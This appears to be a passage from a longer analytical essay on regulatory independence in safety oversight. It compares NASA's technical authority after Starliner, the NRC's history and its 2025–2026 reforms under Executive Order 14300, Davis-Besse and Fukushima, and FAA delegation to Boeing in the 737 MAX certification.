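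After docking, it was unclear who would decide about the return. The mission management team published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that mattered. Technical teams said they had too little time to analyze the data. Some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal in his Challenger testimony. Interviewees remembered yelling, and one compared arguing against the program's position to "pushing a rock uphill."

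The investigators wrote, in a passage quoted by Roberto (2026), that the technical authorities, the space station program and the flight operations directorate all "felt their input was undervalued or ignored." It took "governance intervention" to get more data analysis done before the final decision on the crew's return. People thought the program's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking up.

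This is evidence about perceptions, which the investigators gathered after the event, and Isaacman was publishing criticism of decisions made under his predecessor. Still, the doubters got the cautious outcome. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. The doubters had less reason to exaggerate how hard that outcome was to get than people who had lost the argument, so I would not dismiss their complaints as resentment.

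During the descent another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, leaving only one working thruster to control that axis. The investigators concluded that if that one had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. It kept working, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived if they had been aboard.

NASA could have settled who was in charge by formally declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call," which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. It made no such declaration during the flight. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the agency's outside safety panel, said it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. The Columbia board had seen the same weakness in how managers labeled foam strikes, where the program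 could keep a decision for itself by not classifying an event properly. Isaacman finally classed the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, about 20 months after the docking.

He also said that the leadership failures went "right up to the administrator of NASA", Bill Nelson at the time, and wondered why nobody at that level had stepped in to settle the dispute. Griffin had settled the one he faced in a day. Yet the muddled process of 2024 produced the more cautious decision, so clear authority at the top does not necessarily lead to caution.

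### The panel's four principles

In July 2025, before the Starliner report came out, current and former NASA employees signed an open letter called the Voyager Declaration, objecting to changing technical authority for any reason other than safety and mission assurance.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up in 1968 after the Apollo 1 fire to advise NASA and Congress, addressed technical authority in its 2025 annual report, published on 25 February 2026. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the report set out four principles. A technical authority should be free from budget and schedule pressure, apply the same standards to every program, have enough resources, and have lasting support from NASA's leaders.

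The independence principle restates what the Columbia board had asked for, and Starliner shows why the panel added resources and consistent standards to it. NASA had bought the capsule's development under a fixed-price contract, and the panel found that such contracts affected how many engineers worked on oversight and how much the companies disclosed. The Starliner investigators similarly named NASA's early "hands-off approach" as a root cause, because it left the agency without enough data about the spacecraft. Even a fully independent technical authority needs test data to assess a thruster.

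Leadership commitment is the hardest of the four to write into a rule because it depends on the people a technical authority is most likely to obstruct. The panel worried about leadership changes, staff losses and uncertain budgets. It also recommended that NASA require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls. NASA quoted Isaacman's reply that the report added urgency to changes already under way.

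### The 2026 realignment

On 22 May 2026 Isaacman had the mission directorates report directly to him instead of to Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator. Kshatriya remained in charge of the center directors and also became chief engineer, until then a separate job.

| | Before May 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mission directorates report to | Associate administrator | Administrator |
| Center directors report to | Associate administrator | Associate administrator |
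| Chief engineer | A separate official | The associate administrator |
| First official above both lines | Associate administrator | Administrator |

Isaacman justifies the change in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (2026) by arguing that an associate administrator who no longer runs the programs can keep "maximum objectivity" in his advice, and that this fits the Columbia board's conclusions. On the organization chart he has a point, because the program line and the engineering line now meet only at the Administrator, as Griffin intended in 2006. Scott Pace, a senior NASA official in Griffin's time, told SpacePolicyOnline (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026) that the plan "looks reasonable and reflects many past lessons learned."

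The new chief engineer has also been pressing suppliers to meet the schedule, which the chart does not show. In a September message published in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman told staff that he, Kshatriya and others were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get valves and steering actuators back on schedule. If one of those valves arrives late and engineers have doubts about it, the head of the engineering line will be someone who pushed for its delivery.

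In November Kshatriya launched NASA Builds, an effort to run the centers as "one integrated production enterprise." His memo, reproduced in Cowing (2026), *Amit Kshatriya*, makes a serious argument for it. The government engineers who designed the Mercury capsule in 1958 built and tested early versions themselves, which made them demanding customers when industry built the real ones. More hands-on engineers could well fix the lack of knowledge that resulted from the hands-off approach to Starliner. But they would also be judging hardware that their own organization had promised to deliver, and their chief would be responsible for both the judgment and the delivery.

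The double appointment also changes the balance among the technical authorities. In 2006 the chief engineer and the safety chief had similar standing, and each wrote his own note on the certificate. Under the handbook, the safety chief's authority comes from the associate administrator. If that rule still holds, that authority now comes from the person who is also chief engineer, so a safety chief who disagrees with the engineers is disagreeing with a superior. Some of the daily engineering work may fall to deputies. NASA (2026) named the astronaut Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer from 1 November, and Adam Steltzner of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory became chief engineer for special projects, which include the planned Moon base.

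Isaacman's letter gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend how to "better align, integrate, and empower" the technical authorities while preserving their independence. Kshatriya was therefore advising on the design of a system in which he held one of the main posts. The letter also asked him to consider a new technical authority for operations, which would formally represent people such as flight controllers, one of the groups that felt ignored over Starliner.

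The realignment separates the technical and program lines below the Administrator but ties them more closely together at his level, because he decides final appeals of formal dissents and now also directly supervises the programs. Griffin was in much the same position in 2006, when the White House had set a retirement date for the shuttle.

Isaacman also has a deadline, since he wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. NASA plans the landing, Artemis IV, for 2028. In October 2026 the safety panel praised many of his changes but said it would recommend re-examining the mission's objectives and possibly its design, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Precourt pointed out that NASA requires only one uncrewed test, in which the lander must touch down and restart its engine. The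 lander does not have to show that it can climb back to lunar orbit, which it will have to do with astronauts aboard. The panel can only make recommendations. An engineer who thinks one such test is too few can file a formal dissent, which may go as far as Isaacman.

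## What keeps a nuclear regulator independent of promoters and deadlines?

NASA both flies spacecraft and checks their safety, so a safety dispute can be settled by an Administrator who is also responsible for the launch date. Commercial nuclear power separates the two jobs more fully. A company builds and runs the reactor, but a government agency decides whether to allow it, and the company cannot overrule the agency or dismiss its officials. A government can overrule the agency and dismiss its officials, and governments often want reactors built. A regulator therefore has to be independent of everyone who promotes, owns or sets deadlines for reactors, including the rest of the government.

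### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The first U.S. agency to license nuclear power plants, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was also responsible under a 1954 law for encouraging companies to build them. The AEC's reactor development division controlled much of the money for safety research, but the division's priority was a new type of reactor. In 1972, at public hearings on emergency cooling systems, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules the agency was defending.

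In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Licensing and inspection went to a new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Research and promotion went to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split became a treaty obligation under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994. Article 8 requires each member country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty has no penalties. Members report on themselves and question one another at regular review meetings, and a government can argue that a regulator housed in the energy ministry is separate enough, as Japan's did.

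Under the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, a regulator should be free of political and economic pressure and should have its own competent staff and reliable funding. The government should not give it any duty that conflicts with regulating safety. Countries follow these standards voluntarily.

### The working parts

| Part | What it should prevent | The NRC's version before 2025 |
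|---|---|---|
| Separate statute | Promoters absorbing the regulator or rewriting its job | The 1974 act, under which only the commissioners may issue reactor licenses |
| Fixed terms | A new government replacing everyone at once | Staggered five-year terms, with at most three members from one party |
| Protection from dismissal | Firing over an unwelcome decision | Removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
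| Own budget | Starving the regulator of staff | Mostly fees from license holders, within a budget that the White House and Congress approve |
| Own experts | Reliance on the applicant's analysis | Technical staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards |
| Published votes | Private pressure | Public staff papers, votes and committee letters |

These protections were never complete. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, notes that presidents have always chosen commissioners for their policy views and that Congress has forced the NRC to withdraw one of its own policies. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein puts more weight on the separation of roles inside the agency. The staff evaluate an application and make a recommendation, the advisory committee reviews it separately in public, and the commissioners then decide.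 Staff who disagree can file a "differing professional opinion," the NRC's counterpart to NASA's formal dissent.

Those internal divisions can fail without outside pressure. In 2011, four commissioners complained to the White House that their chairman, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating staff and the advisory committee. President Obama's chief of staff told the commission to get third-party help and quietly pressed Jaczko to resign, but the problem lasted another seven months.

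Stein also notes that the commission may not withhold a license from a reactor that meets the stated requirements. Anyone who can change the requirements can therefore affect every later licensing decision without intervening in individual applications.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC had all six of these protections and still let a badly damaged reactor keep running. The reactor was at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant, on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Its control rods entered the reactor vessel through nozzles in the steel lid, and its cooling water contained boric acid, which eats into ordinary steel if it leaks. Early in 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around such nozzles. A crack that went far enough around could let the pressure eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the vessel.

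On 3 August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have these cracks to inspect by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown at the end of March. In November NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant by the end of the year, but the NRC never issued it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor on 16 February 2002 and run it slightly cooler until then, and the NRC accepted.

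In early March, workers repairing a nozzle found that the acid had eaten a cavity about six inches deep, all the way through the lid's structural steel. Only the stainless steel lining, which was about three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed for the load, had been holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The plant stayed closed for two years.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the proper test was whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand before Challenger's launch.

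Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the finding and said the staff had decided on safety grounds. In 2004 Congress's auditors concluded that the staff's risk estimate was flawed and too low but still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Meserve's defense.

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections, in which acid deposits had hidden parts of the lid. The staff were worried about cracks and did not suspect a cavity, and a more independent agency with the same evidence might not have suspected one either. But the staff did not need to know about the cavity to justify their draft order to close the plant, because nobody could show that the nozzles were sound.

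Congress could put pressure on the NRC without giving instructions about a particular plant. In 1998 Pete Domenici, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that set the NRC's budget, threatened deep cuts unless the agency changed its approach to regulation. NRC officials in 2001 knew that Congress had noticed what their decisions cost the industry.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry promoted nuclear power and also contained the agency that regulated it, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. Officials moved between promotion and regulation during their careers. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check the agency's work but had few powers.

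On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters could hit the plant, far above the height it could withstand. The company gave the regulator that figure four days before the disaster.

A commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. As an example, it described how regulators had years earlier told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, the failure that later destroyed the plant, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. Chubu Electric, another operator, disclosed in 2011 that the safety agency had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting on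 nuclear power.

The safety agency had legal authority over the operators throughout, but its ministry wanted the reactors to run, and its officials knew less about them than the companies did. These two weaknesses reinforced each other. Moving the agency out of the ministry would have addressed only the first.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints the members to five-year terms with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The law also restricted the authority's staff from returning to the agencies that promote nuclear power, to keep them from regulating a future employer. Parliament capped reactor lifetimes at 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20.

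The new authority issued its first formal refusal in November 2024, when it barred the Tsuruga 2 reactor from restarting because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The authority put the burden of proof on the owner, which the NRC had failed to do at Davis-Besse.

The authority did less well when the government wanted a rule changed. In 2022 the cabinet decided to let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting the time they had spent shut down. This meant moving the limit from the law the authority administered to an electricity law the economy ministry administered. Late that year it emerged that the authority's staff had met ministry officials privately about the change before the commissioners discussed it.

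On 13 February 2023 the commissioners approved the plan by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he saw no new scientific finding behind it and no gain in safety. Two members who voted in favor also complained about the process, and one of them, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, said the commission had hurried to meet an outside deadline. The government wanted the bill ready for that session of parliament.

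The authority's leaders had a respectable argument for giving up the fixed limit. They had maintained since 2020 that how long a country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, and that a regulator's job is to decide whether a particular old reactor is safe. Under the new law, the authority examines each reactor at 30 years and at least every ten years after that, and can refuse to let it continue operating. Still, tired or hurried officials cannot bend a fixed limit, and the authority gave it up in a few months on a timetable set by others. The public knows about the hurry only because the commissioners debated and voted in the open.

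### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, aiming to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), required the NRC to propose its changes within nine months and finish them within 18, by 23 November 2026.

Under the new rules, the NRC would have at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may continue. The deadlines would pause only for the applicant's failures. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, so the agency loses money when a review runs over.

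The time limits apply to decisions, and the NRC may still refuse an application. A deadline would not harm safety if the NRC refused every application that still had an open safety question on the last day. But reviewers who have spent 17 months on a design and have one question left may find it easier to approve with conditions than to refuse. Researchers have found more safety problems with drugs that American regulators approved just before a deadline.

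Other parts of the order concern who does the checking and what they check. Trump told the NRC to reorganize, in consultation with staff from his Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and to cut jobs, though the reactor licensing staff could grow. He told it to shrink the advisory committee to the legal minimum and direct it toward "truly novel or noteworthy" questions. For reactor designs the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, the NRC was to look only at new risks.

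He also ordered that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety," and that the agency weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power in licensing. The order cites a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, in which Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes this as a directive "to rapidly promote nuclear power." A regulator can avoid unnecessary limits without promoting nuclear power, but a duty to promote it is hard to reconcile with Article 8.

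### Control of the commissioners and the rules

Three weeks after the order, on 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029, to tell him he was fired. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. He had criticized cuts to the federal workforce, as Camacho reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted faster licensing, announced her resignation in July. She cited family reasons, but people who spoke to her told Camacho that she was resigning in protest or because she expected to lose her job anyway.

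Camacho's sources, many of them anonymous, described a meeting that summer at which the head of White House personnel made clear to Caputo that the energy secretary was in charge. The Energy Department, which descends from the agency that took over promotion in 1974, also has a role in proposing reforms to the NRC. Seth Cohen, a senior legal adviser at the department, sits on a steering committee that does this work. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that he had objected when Cohen spoke of the NRC rubber-stamping designs that the Energy and Defense Departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting said Cohen was only proposing that the agencies review designs at the same time.

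The White House also gained control over the rules. Another order, from February 2025, requires the NRC to send significant draft rules to a White House office for review. If the two cannot agree, the president decides. The public sees a draft only after the NRC and the office have agreed on it, which Steve Burns, who chaired the NRC under Obama, thinks has made the process less transparent. Given Stein's point about requirements, this power matters more than interference with any single license.

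The NRC has lost more than a tenth of its staff, with buyouts accounting for about a third of the departures. In February 2026 it announced a reorganization while under pressure from licensing deadlines and the reform workload, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*. Trump had by then named Ho Nieh chairman. Nieh, a Republican, had joined the commission in December.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the commissioners' legal protection against dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired without giving a legal cause. The justices held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not protect such officials from dismissal. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The ruling overturned a precedent that independent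 agencies had relied on since 1935.

The ruling probably covers multimember agencies that issue binding rules, judge cases and bring lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The NRC writes binding rules and judges contested license cases. However, the case was not about the NRC, and the justices did not define the limits of executive power. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies whose protection from removal is now in doubt, the National Law Review reports. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history.

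The majority argued that voters have no one to blame when an unelected commissioner whom nobody can dismiss makes a bad decision. The justices also thought that officials freed from the president's control often take direction from Congress instead, and Domenici's threat is an example. But presidential control also puts the person with the most ambitious building target in charge of the safety agency.

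Congress can still protect the NRC in other ways. For example, it could add procedures or require enough votes for a decision that at least one member from the minority party must agree. Stein notes that the NRC already needs three commissioners to vote before it can act, so a president who emptied the commission could not get new reactors licensed. But an empty commission also could not tighten rules for the reactors already running.

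### What the NRC had finished by the deadline

In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on target to meet the executive order's 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), but they missed it. The agency had planned 27 sets of rule changes. Its May account of the order's first year listed five final rules and seven proposals (NRC, 2026). In September, Nieh told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that the work would continue well into 2027.

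| Rule | Latest step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing route for advanced reactors (Part 53) | Final, March 2026 | A flexible alternative to rules written for older designs |
| Test data from the Energy and War Departments | Final, October 2026 | Applicants may use the departments' results in their case |
| Contested hearings | Final, October 2026 | Most cases finish in about a year, the simplest in six months |
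| Advisory committee | Direct final rule, November 2026 | Reviews concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues |
| Reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight | Proposed, comments until 9 November 2026 | Rewrites much of the existing framework |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, July 2026 | Drops the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle |

Trump had less to do with the first of these than the table might suggest, because Congress had asked for it in 2019. The rule on test data was the first major change to the reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). PRIA's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists one large proposal as covering reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight. The comment period for that proposal closed two weeks before the deadline.

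White House review has caused some of the delay. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, complained to Camacho that the administration was adding hurdles while cutting the time for outside experts to comment.

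The NRC is narrowing the advisory committee's work through a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage and is meant for changes the agency considers noncontroversial. This is a large change to treat as noncontroversial, because the committee is one of the agency's three internal checks. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, and Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes him saying it reflects the committee's mission. The committee will still review first-of-a-kind designs, which include most advanced reactors. The risk lies in cases that seem ordinary but turn out not to be. Davis-Besse, for example, was a familiar type of reactor and would not have looked novel in 2001.

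### The case for speed

According to Trump's order, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two of those it authorized afterward have entered commercial operation. Reformers also argue that a regulator that bills by the hour has little reason to hurry. Stein found that since 2019 the commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, although their own standard is 18 to 60 days, and had finished only a fifth of their votes on time. No president removed anyone for neglect of duty in that period. A single commissioner sometimes blocks a rule by never voting.

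Delay also kills people, because other power plants burn fuel in the meantime. In the *Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and gas about three. A one-gigawatt reactor produces nearly eight terawatt-hours a year. If it would have replaced coal, each year of delay causes nearly 200 deaths and emits seven or eight million tons of carbon dioxide. If it would have replaced gas, the figures are about 20 deaths and three million tons. After Fukushima, Japan shut its reactors and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more than a thousand people died because they heated their homes less as a result.

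The reformers think a regulator bears too small a share, *t*, of the delay cost *D*. An official who bears a share *s* of the loss has a personal reason to wait when *spL* > *tD*, which is the same as the public-interest test, *pL* > *D*, only when *s* equals *t*. Time limits, capped fees and the fear of dismissal all raise *t*, which is an improvement up to a point. In the earlier example, with an expected loss of 10 and a delay cost of 5, a regulator who bears a fifth of the loss still makes the right choice as long as *t* stays below two-fifths. Nobody can measure these shares, so the formula cannot be used to tell whether the order has gone too far. Davis-Besse shows that *t* was above zero even in 2001.

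Some of the reforms save time without changing any safety standard. Contested hearings used to start only after the staff finished their technical review. Now they start once the NRC admits an objection for hearing and run at the same time as the review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC renewed the license of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest renewal review so far, and issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. Nieh told Murphy that the agency would take more time if a decision needed it and would never issue an unsafe one.

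### The case against the way it is happening

Much of the disagreement is about whether licensing is what holds reactors back. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. The history of the two reactors in the order's count, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, supports his view. The NRC took about four years to license them, finishing in 2012, and the owners took another eleven or twelve to get them running. The NRC licensed twelve other reactors of that generation, and no company has finished one. But regulation can also slow construction. An NRC rule on aircraft impacts forced changes to Vogtle's design, and Trump's order would make such late changes harder to demand. On this evidence, an 18-month limit on licensing would have saved Vogtle two or three years out of fifteen.

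Allison Macfarlane, another Obama-era chair, told Camacho that an agency that takes instructions from the White House or other agencies on how to do its job is not independent, and that the influence of politicians and industry affects public safety. Three current officials told him anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. Nieh rejects this. He told Murphy that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions," but added that the NRC, like other executive agencies, follows the administration's general policies. David Curtis, an NRC official, defended the agency's independence in March but also said that its rule-making had to be "in lockstep as a federal government."

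The radiation proposal is the hardest to justify on grounds of speed alone. The NRC assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, so besides setting maximum doses, it has required license holders to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below them. Scientists disagree about whether the assumption holds at low doses, and an independent regulator could reasonably change its mind. But Trump called the model flawed in the same order that told the NRC to reconsider it. In January 2026 the energy secretary dropped the principle in his own department, writing in a memo that he did so partly to advance the department's discussions with the NRC. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the dose limits will stay the same and that facilities will have to do more as they approach them. Nieh describes this as removing ambiguity, but it also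 removes a duty to reduce doses that are already legal.

Burns objects less than Macfarlane to the details. He called it "a good thing" that NRC staff may now observe the Energy and Defense Departments' reviews of new designs, and said the real test would be what the NRC does with designs those departments have already approved. Trump had told the NRC not to revisit risks that the departments had addressed, and its final rule in October is some evidence that it can still resist such pressure. Applicants may use the departments' data, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one.

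## What happens when a company's own employees hold the regulator's veto?

The NRC's own engineers review reactor designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American airliner before an airline can fly it, but it leaves most of the reviewing to the manufacturer's employees. Under this arrangement, called delegated authority, they use the FAA's approval power on its behalf. Boeing employees held this authority when the company developed the 737 MAX. Two of the airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

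### How the FAA delegates

The FAA issues a type certificate for a design and an airworthiness certificate for each finished airplane. For both, the manufacturer has to show that the design or airplane meets the rules, and someone acting for the FAA has to find that it does. When the FAA delegates that finding to Boeing, a Boeing employee checks the evidence that other Boeing employees have presented.

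Boeing has worked this way since 2009 under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company set up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a February 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes, describes the rules. A unit member performing a delegated task is legally separate from the company and must act independently of it. Boeing must give members enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. But Boeing also pays them and can promote, move or dismiss them like its other employees. The FAA can take away a member's authority but has no control over the member's employment.

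The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing picked the members of its unit and its managers supervised them.

The FAA delegates because manufacturers' engineers know their products better than it does, and because there is too much for its own staff to check. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That year the office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for about 1,500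 unit members.

The FAA planned to keep responsibility for anything new or critical to safety and delegate the rest. This division depends heavily on what counts as new, and the FAA learns about a design mainly from the company that wants it approved.

### One piece of software on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward and higher. In some steep maneuvers the nose tended to rise, and the pilot's control column went slack where FAA rules require a smooth response. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The airplane had two sensors measuring the angle at which air met the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time.

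Cost and schedule pressure affected MCAS through pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if they needed it. In early May 2013, the MAX's chief project engineer listed a change required by MCAS as one of the threats to this goal. Later that month, employees logged a related problem in a company database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." They suggested dropping the name MCAS.

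According to an email of 7 June 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact." So they decided to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabilizer. They asked a delegated engineer whether this was acceptable, and the engineer agreed. The House committee found no evidence that the engineer told the FAA.

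The engineer had been asked to approve only a way of describing a dangerous part, but the description affected how closely the FAA would look. An international team of regulators later concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have opened a formal review. The review would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the pilot's main control over the nose. Columbia's managers had similarly kept foam strikes out of the anomaly process by classifying them as something else. Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the MAX's certification to Boeing, which was given 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and had 79 of 91 by November 2016.

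Boeing disputes this account. Its lawyer wrote to the committee that employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, by name and as a "new" system. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, conceded that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that it was technically part of Speed Trim. But the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments. The Transportation Department's inspector general also reported that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS, according to Claims Journal (2020). In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

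In December 2015 a delegated engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. On 30 March 2016 managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer much farther. About three hours later Boeing asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. That June someone on the delegated side asked again about faulty sensor readings, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly instead of shutting it down.

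Four delegated engineers also knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

The committee did not establish that anyone had threatened these engineers, and some may have believed their colleagues' answers. But everyone on the program knew the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to it.

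### Undue pressure, in numbers

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers, and 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure" while 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show whether pressure changed any approval, but these figures are high for a job whose rules forbid interference.

According to an inspector general's report quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, Boeing and the FAA later identified undue pressure at several Boeing sites, and the FAA took formal action in November 2018. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties, alleging that Boeing had structured its unit improperly and that managers in South Carolina had pressured or interfered with FAA designees. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the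 FAA still had trouble handling such allegations in Boeing's factories.

In a draft survey from February 2020, 56 percent of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency, and 54 percent thought the agency delegated inappropriately. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. Returning a decision from Boeing's employees to the FAA would therefore still leave it with people Boeing could lobby.

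### Repairs

The FAA had tried to fix the problem before the crashes. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in Boeing's unit from advocating for the company. The survey in which 39 percent reported perceiving pressure came a year later.

Congress went further in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but made it unlawful for a supervisor to interfere with a unit member, and barred manufacturers from stopping members who want to talk to the FAA. The FAA must now approve each new engineer a company selects. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command, a requirement that would have covered MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings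 on a critical system.

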